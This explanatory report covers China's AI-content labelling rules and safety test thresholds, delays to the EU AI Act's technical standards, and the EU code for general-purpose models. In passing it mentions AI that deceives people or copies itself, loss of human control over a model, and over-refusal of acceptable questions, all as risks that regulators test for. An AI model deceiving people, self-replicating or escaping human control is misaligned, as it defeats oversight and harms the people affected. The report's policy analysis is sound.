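The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released draft labelling measures in September 2024 and took comments until 14 October (China Daily, 2024). The draft measures already required providers to follow mandatory national standards. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the draft measures covered all internet information services aimed at the public in mainland China, and a draft of the standard went out for consultation at the same time.

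The final standard, GB 45438-2025, appeared on 28 February 2025. The CAC, two ministries and the broadcasting regulator published the final measures on 14 March, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Both took effect on 1 September, so companies had 185 days to prepare for the standard and 171 days for the measures. Qiao rounds this to a six-month grace period in *China’s New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect* (2025).

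No public document appears to have given TC260 a deadline for this work, so it is not possible to say whether the committee met one. TC260's role is also unclear. Loeb & Loeb credit TC260 and the market regulator with finalising the standard, but the foreword to the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), the full text of GB 45438-2025, lists the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as the body that proposed and manages it. That office and the CAC are one organisation with two names, so the CAC controlled both documents. This probably explains their close timing better than a deadline would.

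The start date was still a practical deadline, because the measures would have been hard to apply without the standard. The standard easily met that deadline, although some supporting guidance came later. TC260 published rules for coding service providers' names on 14 March, but was still preparing advice on metadata for particular file formats.

### Visible labels and hidden fields

Providers must add a visible label when their service could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's examples include chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping and image generation. A written or spoken label has to contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with a word for "generated" or "synthesised".

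| Medium | Form of label | Position | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Clear font and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Height at least 5% of the image's shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames | Height at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |

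The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". It meets the standard, but few listeners are likely to know what it means.

The hidden label goes in the file's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The field has seven entries. The company that generates the content fills in a label value, its name or code, and a unique number for the item. The platform that distributes the content adds its own name or code and its own number for the item. Each company also has a reserved entry for security information, such as a digital signature.

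The signature is optional, and so is a watermark. The measures encourage watermarks, and the standard permits them but sets no requirements for them.

### One picture, from generator to platform

Suppose someone uses a Chinese image generator to make a realistic picture of a flooded hospital, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. The shortest side is 1,080 pixels, so the words "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in the corner must be at least 54 pixels high. The generator sets the label value to 1, meaning AI-generated, and adds its own name and a number for the picture. At this stage it also copies that name and number into the two entries meant for a platform.

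The user then posts the picture on a social network. The measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require the network to check the metadata. It finds the hidden label, puts a clear notice beside the post and replaces the two platform entries with its own name and number. The file keeps a single hidden label that identifies both companies.

If the user instead takes a screenshot and crops out the corner, both labels disappear. The user must still declare that the picture is AI-generated. If they do, the network must tell viewers that it may be AI-generated (label value 2). If they don't, but the network detects traces of AI generation, it must label the picture as suspected AI content (value 3). If its software misses the traces, the picture circulates without a label.

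This last step is the least specific part of the system. The regulator specified the height of the letters on labels, but neither document sets how much unmarked AI content a platform must catch or how many genuine photographs it may wrongly flag. The measures also don't include an appeal process for photographers whose genuine pictures get the "suspected" notice.

### Pass marks for AI services

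TC260 set stricter numerical tests for a different problem, the safety of what AI services produce. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, supports China's interim rules on generative AI. In it, TC260 tells companies to assess their services and submit the results when they file with the regulator.

The interim rules took effect in August 2023. TC260 consulted on its draft from 11 to 25 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, and released TC260-003 on 29 February 2024, about six months after the rules began. It then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Comments on the draft national standard closed on 22 July 2024, according to Geopolitechs's *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (2024). The final text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements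 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, whereas GB 45438 is mandatory.

Both versions list 31 risks, from incitement to subvert the state to age discrimination and breaches of privacy. They use the same main figures.

| What the company tests | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
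|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid the 31 risks | At least 2,000 | 1,000 questions for each method of checking | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
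| Training data, checked by software | Not applicable | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The largest bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning political and social content or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It should update all the banks at least once a month.

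In the two refusal tests, a model must refuse at least 285 of 300 dangerous questions and no more than 15 of 300 acceptable ones. A model that refused everything would pass the first test and fail the second.

An auditor could apply these rules much more easily than the "risk tolerance" in NIST's framework, which each organisation sets for itself. But a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, and an insult about someone's occupation lowers the score as much as encouragement of terrorism. A model that gives acceptable answers 89 per cent of the time would also pass by chance about one time in six.

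The company also writes its own question banks, so it could raise its score by writing easier questions. Under TC260-003, the company may assess itself, and it can report that it fails a requirement if it explains how it plans to comply. In GB/T 45654, the 90 per cent mark is in the main text, but the bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

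Neither set of figures measures the dangers that NIST's misuse guidance focused on. Under TC260-003, providers should pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological weapons, but the document includes no test for any of these.

### What companies have done

Some services added notices before they had to. *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025) describes a user who noticed a new disclaimer on an AI app's travel advice in March 2025. A week before the measures took effect, an electronics industry association, the 中国电子信息行业联合会, published its own standard on how well companies manage their labels, *人工智能生成合成内容标识管理能力要求* (2025), which includes an example of a scoring method. This suggests that the industry was preparing, but doesn't show how many companies were ready.

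The broadest claim of compliance comes from the regulator, the CAC. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) cites the CAC as saying that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had "stepped up compliance with the AI-labeling requirements", and that platforms including Douyin, Weibo and Bilibili had improved their detection of manipulated faces and cloned voices. The CAC did not say what share of AI content carried a label before or after these changes.

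No independent audit of Chinese platforms seems to be public, and there is little evidence even for platforms elsewhere. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites a 2025 study of short videos with AI-related hashtags, in which only 52 per cent of those on YouTube and 38 per cent on TikTok carried the platform's AI label. ByteDance developed both TikTok and Douyin, but the Chinese measures don't govern TikTok, so Douyin's rate could be much higher. The study does show that many self-described AI videos can go unlabelled even on a platform with a labelling policy.

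There is better evidence of enforcement. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI. Its first phase targeted problems including poor labelling, unregistered models, weak safety filters and the poisoning of training data. By early July officials had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, according to Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026), but the regulator did not give a separate total for labelling.

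The second phase concentrated on false information, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. On 2 September, Xinhua reported totals of 5.61 million items removed and action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a report on the campaign by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, links to an earlier item about 13,421 accounts penalised over false information without AI labels. These accounts had also posted falsehoods, so the number doesn't show how often officials punish a missing label alone.

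### Removal, censorship and cost

The labels are easy to remove, as the screenshot shows. The measures also allow a provider to supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a log for at least six months. This exception makes sense for a film studio that doesn't want "AI-generated" across every shot, but it also helps someone willing to break the agreement to deceive people.

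The regulator relies more on law than on technology to prevent tampering with labels. The measures ban anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or from providing tools for doing so. A stronger mark might have cost more or damaged the content. But requiring a signature in the reserved metadata entry would have made forged labels easier to detect without altering the content.

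A more serious objection is that the state can use the same system to control speech. Officials have described labels as a way to trace content as well as warn viewers. The hidden label identifies the company and the item, not the user, but a company that links item numbers to accounts could identify the person who made a picture. This would help the police trace the makers of political satire just as much as the makers of deepfakes used in fraud.

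The political purpose is explicit in the safety requirements. Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "socialist core values", including harm to the national image. The questions a model must not refuse cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't avoid these subjects by programming its model to decline them. TC260-003 also directs companies to guide their models towards "positive" content.

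The 2026 campaign policed taste as well as deception. The examples in 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), a state news site's copy of the regulator's notice, include fake disaster scenes, cloned celebrities, and accounts that used AI to rework *Journey to the West* and other classic novels in ways that subverted the characters. A label would tell viewers that such a reworking was artificial, but the regulator objected to its content. A CAC official quoted by Geopolitechs, in *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, said the labelling measures were meant to protect citizens' rights and the public interest, among other aims, and the campaign shows that the CAC interprets the public interest broadly.

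Cost is also a concern because the measures make no exception for small firms. Detecting unmarked AI content is expensive, unlike printing a few words on a picture and filling in metadata, and a small discussion forum has the same duty to act on suspected content as Douyin. Companies that offer their own AI service also need the question banks and a library of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords, which they should update weekly.

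According to Geopolitechs, in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, regulators published the standard and the coding rules with the measures in response to companies' frustration with vague regulations. Small firms without legal departments probably gain most from being told exactly what to write and where. This reduces the cost of working out the rule, but not the cost of a detector.

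## Europe's late technical standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assists the police or helps run critical infrastructure. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for these requirements by April 2025. The two organisations published the first standard in July 2026, fifteen months late, and the others appear unfinished. The EU has meanwhile postponed the requirements.

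### From April 2025 to 2027

The official deadlines appear in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national governments by the secretariat of the joint committee, JTC 21. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to adopt the standards by April 2025, basing its request on the proposal for the Act. In the second quarter of 2025 it replaced that request with one based on the Act itself and moved the deadline to August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

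The delay was publicly known before the first deadline expired. In April 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), a trade union bulletin on the committee's work, said that delays "should however be anticipated". The same month, Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reported that standards scheduled for August 2025 would not be ready until 2026. The August date was presumably CEN and CENELEC's own working target, since it was four months after the Commission's deadline.

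The second deadline soon looked doubtful too. In September 2025, the JTC 21 secretariat expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. In October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gave the fourth quarter as the target. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later reported that several standards would arrive only by April 2027. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), forecasts publication on 30 March 2027, almost two years after the original deadline.

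The table shows how far each main standard had come by December 2026. The subjects and articles are those in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of the quality management standard. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard, and CEN drops the "pr" on publication.)

| Standard | Subject | Articles of the AI Act | Last confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026, apparently not yet cited in the Official Journal |
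| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Sent to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | Draft, apparently unpublished |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Draft, apparently unpublished |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft, apparently unpublished |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Draft, apparently unpublished |
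| prEN 18283 | Bias | Supports 10 | Draft, apparently unpublished |

JTC 21 is also writing a framework for conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. The framework, too, appears to be unpublished.

EN 18286 met the second deadline by a few weeks. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert also lists the standard as "in force" from 14 October. This could mislead companies, because the presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), marks EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized" under the Act. Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, also found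 no citation when it updated its guide after publication.

### Why the first timetable was tight

A working group inside the joint committee drafts a European standard and debates it until the members broadly agree. The national standards bodies then open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote. The working group considers the comments and revises the draft. In the formal vote, which usually lasts eight weeks, the national bodies accept or reject the revised version. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request, and cites it in the Official Journal if it satisfies both.

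EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard to have completed most of these steps, so its dates are the best available evidence of how long they take. JTC 21 had adopted the project by September 2024, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024).

| Step | Dates for EN 18286 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting in JTC 21 | September 2024 to 30 October 2025 | About 13 months |
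| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Resolving comments and formal vote | 22 January to 11 June 2026 | 20 weeks |
| Approval and publication | 11 June to 30 July 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Commission assessment and citation | Apparently unfinished in December 2026 | More than 4 months so far |

EN 18286 took about 22 months from the start of drafting to publication, even with special measures to speed it up. The 2023 request allowed about 23 months, so a committee working at the same pace would have finished about a month early if it had started on the day of the request.

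The committee also could not have finished drafting in 2023, because the law was still under negotiation. The EU published the final Act in July 2024. EN 18286 took nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, a standard due at the end of April 2025 would have had to enter its enquiry by the end of July 2024, so the experts would have had less than three weeks after the Act's publication to compare their drafts with the final law.

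JTC 21's own schedule for the risk management standard could not have met the deadline either. Work on the standard began on 9 April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The catalogue shows that the draft was due to enter its enquiry on 12 February 2025. The twelve-week enquiry would then have run until 7 May 2025, after the April deadline. The draft was fifteen months late for that step.

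### Other causes of delay

The tight timetable explains only part of the delay. The secretariat told governments that the subject was technically complex, that consensus took time and that many of the experts were new to writing standards. Smith, a participant in AI standards work, adds that the regulator wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down.

The European Commission found basic problems in the drafts only two months before the first deadline. According to its reply to a later inquiry, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found faults in the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and in how they fitted together. A working group can correct a weak test quickly, but a disagreement about which standard should contain the test affects several groups.

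JTC 21 had few existing texts it could reuse. In 2024 it declined to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, because of what ETUC's newsletter called the "specificities of the European context". According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the Act, indicated in May 2024 that the committee could not use ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management standard. The committee therefore took up its own quality management project a year or more after the original request.

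Late standards are common in EU product law. Smith's examples include radio equipment, which had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, and a cement standard whose revision has lasted more than a decade. Smith suggests that AI is a little harder to standardise than cement.

### The October 2025 measures

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee their committees, intervened in autumn 2025. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). On 14–16 October they went further and asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard after a positive enquiry vote, without a formal vote.

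Further changes followed at a meeting in Copenhagen. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The Commission also agreed to assess each requested standard before its public enquiry, which should catch serious faults in time to correct them. However, each draft now has to pass an extra check before outsiders can see it.

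Skipping the formal vote saves at least eight weeks, but losing the vote matters less than postponing the response to comments. The working group normally revises the draft in response to the enquiry, but under the shortcut CEN and CENELEC would publish the text and address the comments in the next version. For example, a consumer group might find during the enquiry that a test for bias misses disabled applicants. If the national bodies have voted in favour, the flawed test could still go into the published standard, and companies could rely on it until the revision.

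Another concern about the drafting group is that experts who are already active tend to be those whose employers can pay for their time. At a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event in January, the European Trade Union Confederation said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. The Confederation's influence on votes depends on the national bodies, and it does not have an expert for each of the 34 members. It said its formal right to give an opinion had "limited teeth". Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules, and sees a conflict between speed and broad consensus.

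CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. The small group would send its drafts to the full working groups "for information and final comments", and the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. The reply answers the criticism about secrecy better than the one about weaker consensus. A working group has less influence when it receives a nearly finished text than when it writes the text itself, and comments in the enquiry matter less if the organisations can postpone their response.

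CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have used the voting shortcut for EN 18286. Its catalogue entry records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, and Lumenova AI refers to a revised text after the enquiry. The standard still came out six months earlier than forecast in its December 2025 catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). The six delayed drafts are a better test of the small drafting group. With less than a month of the fourth quarter left, there is no sign that CEN and CENELEC have published them.

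### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 16 July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group argued that the public should know who drafts harmonised standards because these standards form part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also said large companies dominated the work.

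The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In the opening letter, Anjinho (2025) requested documents for inspection and asked the Commission how it monitored the process.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and that it would review every finished standard. It said it had no record of the experts' affiliations beyond the national body that had appointed them. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in releasing certain harmonised standards because they formed part of EU law. In the Commission's view, that reasoning applies only once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

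This position makes legal sense but gives the public access only after the important choices have been made. Anyone can comment during the enquiry, but without the minutes they can't tell which options the experts rejected or whose interests those experts represented.

The evidence on industry's influence is unclear. The Commission cited a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. But an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted to know whether this was the case. The Commission also argued that industry should have a central role because companies are the main users of the standards and have much of the technical knowledge.

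In April 2026 Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions about agendas, minutes and membership remained open. On 25 November 2026 Anjinho found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and would review the results (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press for more openness, the complainant's main demand, and made several suggestions. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and the decision does not oblige them to publish anything.

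### What the quality management standard adds

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it, to have a quality management system. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 turns that article into clauses an auditor can follow. The published version may differ in places because JTC 21 revised the draft after the enquiry.

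Some clauses in the draft add little to the Act. For data management, the draft repeats the Act's list of tasks, from collection and labelling to storage, almost word for word. It also requires the provider to define processes for planning and preparing data, and to decide how to destroy or archive data it no longer uses.

The Act requires test procedures before, during and after development. The draft's clause on testing adds that a provider's test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The plans must also describe the test conditions so that someone else can reproduce them, and the provider must keep evidence of the results.

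Suppose a company sells software that shortlists job applicants. The company decides that, when men and women are equally qualified, the percentages of each group shortlisted should differ by no more than 5 points. In a test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the software shortlists 300 men (30 per cent) and 240 women (24 per cent). The gap is 6 points, so the software fails and the company has to act. An auditor could check the written limit, repeat the test and ask what the company did next.

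The same software would have passed if the company had chosen a limit of 8 points. The draft does not specify what limit to use, how many applicants to test or how to establish that two groups are equally qualified. It refers providers to the bias, dataset and accuracy standards for methods, but those are still unfinished.

The draft requires providers to report a serious incident to the authorities within two days if it involves critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies and 15 days in other cases. These limits are easy to check, but the Act already sets them.

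Two other parts of the draft go further than the Act's general wording. A provider must be able to trace each version of a system to its documents and to the businesses that received it, which would help with a recall. The draft also describes how a company can plan changes to a system that keeps learning after release. The company specifies in advance what may change, how it will test each change and what results it will accept. This is useful advice on a difficult problem, although most of it is optional.

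The risk management clause of EN 18286 supports a presumption of conformity only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9 of the Act, and the standard for Article 9 is still a draft. A company could therefore build the whole quality system and still have to prove by other means that it manages risk adequately.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, describes a process for managing risk throughout an AI system's life. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. The process covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which is unusual for a product standard.

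The quality management draft borrows definitions from prEN 18228 that show how JTC 21 approached those rights. To judge how severe a violation would be, a provider should consider how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo the damage, and whether the victims would include children. The provider can check its conclusions by consulting the people affected, testing the system in real conditions or bringing in independent experts. Article 9 does not go into this much detail.

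As with the testing clause, the company sets the limit on acceptable risk. According to DIN's project page, prEN 18228 requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. The hospital in the earlier NIST framework example could also set its own limit. A European provider would have less room to ignore the result, because the Act's requirements are binding and an authority can challenge its choice of limit.

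A private committee has good reason to leave the level of acceptable risk open, because it has no democratic mandate to decide how much discrimination a recruitment tool may cause. But the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes clear wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices" and tests that produce objective, repeatable evidence. A standard could meet these criteria without fixing the level if it specified how to calculate the risk, what evidence to use and who must approve the decision. The Commission must judge whether prEN 18228 does this well enough.

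### The postponement of the high-risk duties

Late standards did not legally prevent the high-risk duties from starting in August 2026. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that providers could develop high-risk systems without the standards. The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications", binding technical requirements that can stand in for missing standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it did not plan to use this power but might issue guidance instead.

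Several governments wanted to pause parts of the AI Act until the standards were ready, arguing that companies could not comply without technical benchmarks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The European Parliament adopted the package's AI provisions in June 2026, weeks before the duties were to take effect.

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For the eight categories of use in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and law enforcement, the start date moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, it moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The duties stayed largely the same.

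Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay leaves those demands in place. But more time was a sensible response to the missing standards. If the original date had stood, companies would have had only one standard, published three days before that date and without legal effect.

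The new date leaves less than 16 months of spare time. If CEN and CENELEC publish the risk management standard on 30 March 2027, as forecast, the Commission will have about eight months to assess and cite it before the Annex III duties begin. Companies need part of that period to adapt their products. The forecast is plausible. A twelve-week enquiry from 7 May 2026 would have closed at the end of July, and if the remaining steps take as long as they did for EN 18286, publication would come in early February 2027.

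The postponement also weakens the next deadline. CEN and CENELEC missed a date in 2025 without penalty, and lawmakers then moved the legal duties to fit the new forecast. Companies that dislike the Act now have a reason to hope that slow standards will produce another delay, and some of these companies employ experts on the committee. There is no public evidence that anyone has slowed the work on purpose, but the people who write the standards now have influence over when the law applies.

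### What companies did while they waited

Much of the public evidence concerns companies' reactions to the delay rather than changes to their products. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that European banks welcomed the postponement, although they still had to disclose chatbot use to customers from August.

Cost is one reason for the relief. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain types of high-risk AI. A bank with 20 such systems would pay between €477,000 and €808,000. The delay postpones this spending but does not reduce it, and a company that built its procedures before the standards were final might have to pay to redo some of the work.

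Companies that did not want to wait could start with ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. The draft of EN 18286 includes tables that match its clauses to both, so much of that work should carry over. A company can also design its own method, which costs more and offers less certainty.

Smith writes that nearly all radio equipment manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment of their products' cybersecurity until the standards for it arrived in 2025. Late standards should have a narrower effect on AI companies, because the Act lets most Annex III providers assess their own systems with or without harmonised standards. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception and need an outside assessor if they can't rely on a harmonised standard or a common specification.

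For a long time, companies also had trouble finding out what was coming. Smith built a free website to track the standards because only people with access to committee meetings or fragments of their minutes had been able to get a clear picture. Since July 2026, companies have been able to buy EN 18286 and compare their procedures with it. None appears to have said publicly that it changed a test or delayed a product because of the standard. Adopting EN 18286 gives a company a well-organised set of procedures, but no legal advantage until the Commission cites the standard.

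## The European Commission's codes of practice and guidelines

The AI Act also required documents from the European Commission and its AI Office, which could produce them without waiting for CEN and CENELEC's experts to agree. Three of these were a code of practice for general-purpose models, guidelines on the definition of a high-risk system, and a code of practice on marking AI-generated content. The Commission published both codes shortly before the corresponding duties began. It missed its deadline for the high-risk guidelines and appears not to have adopted them by early December 2026.

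| Document | Date set by the AI Act | Text published | Start of the matching duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Final, 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Guidelines on high-risk systems | 2 February 2026 | Draft, 19 May 2026 | Moved from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Code on marking and labelling | None | Final, 10 June 2026 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |

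### The code for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The Act called for a code of practice for these models within nine months of becoming law, about as long as Executive Order 14110 gave NIST. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write binding rules instead.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text. More than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others contributed, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a copy of the Commission's announcement. The chairs published three drafts and took comments on each. Unlike the leaders of a standards committee, they could settle disagreements without a vote or consensus.

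Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that the code, due in May 2025, was published on 10 July. It was 69 days late and left companies 23 days before their duties began. That is too short to redesign a testing programme, but companies had at least a year before they risked a fine, because the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

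The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the national governments, judged the code adequate, so companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models. For now the code takes their place, but following it does not give companies the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

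### From a biological risk to a release decision

The safety chapter lists four risks that all signatories must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

A fictional company, Tarnbrook, is assessing the biological risk of a new model. It begins with a scenario in which someone with a biology degree but little laboratory experience tries to grow a known pathogen and asks the model why each attempt fails.

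To analyse the risk, Tarnbrook then reviews published research and past incidents, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. In one test, the model correctly answers 108 of 200 questions (54 per cent) about failed experiments.

The company judges that result against "risk tiers", which it must define in a written safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. In Tarnbrook's framework, a score of 60 per cent marks the tier at which a model gives a novice serious help and needs stronger safeguards.

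The model's score of 54 per cent is below that threshold, but the code also requires a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that may not work as planned. Tarnbrook adds 10 points because its testers may not have obtained the model's best performance. This raises the score to 64 per cent, so the company treats the model as having reached the higher tier. It adds filters, monitors accounts for suspicious requests and tests the model again with these safeguards in place.

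Tarnbrook can go ahead only if it then judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must improve the safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. It normally also needs an independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. By the time of release, it must send the AI Office a report explaining its tests and its decision.

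This procedure is stricter than the second draft of NIST's misuse guidance, in which NIST told companies only to consider their risk tolerances. But Tarnbrook chose both the 60 per cent line and the 10-point margin, and a competitor that chose 80 per cent and 5 points could release the same model without the extra filters. However, the AI Office sees the reasoning and can challenge it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers of new models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

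Commitment 8 of the code also requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking independently that the risk management system works. At Tarnbrook, these might go to a board committee, the head of research, a chief risk officer and an internal auditor. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

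Even this part needed further explanation. In October 2026, more than fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which offers a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities.

### Who signed the general-purpose code

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, so some early names seem to have dropped off the list.

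| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

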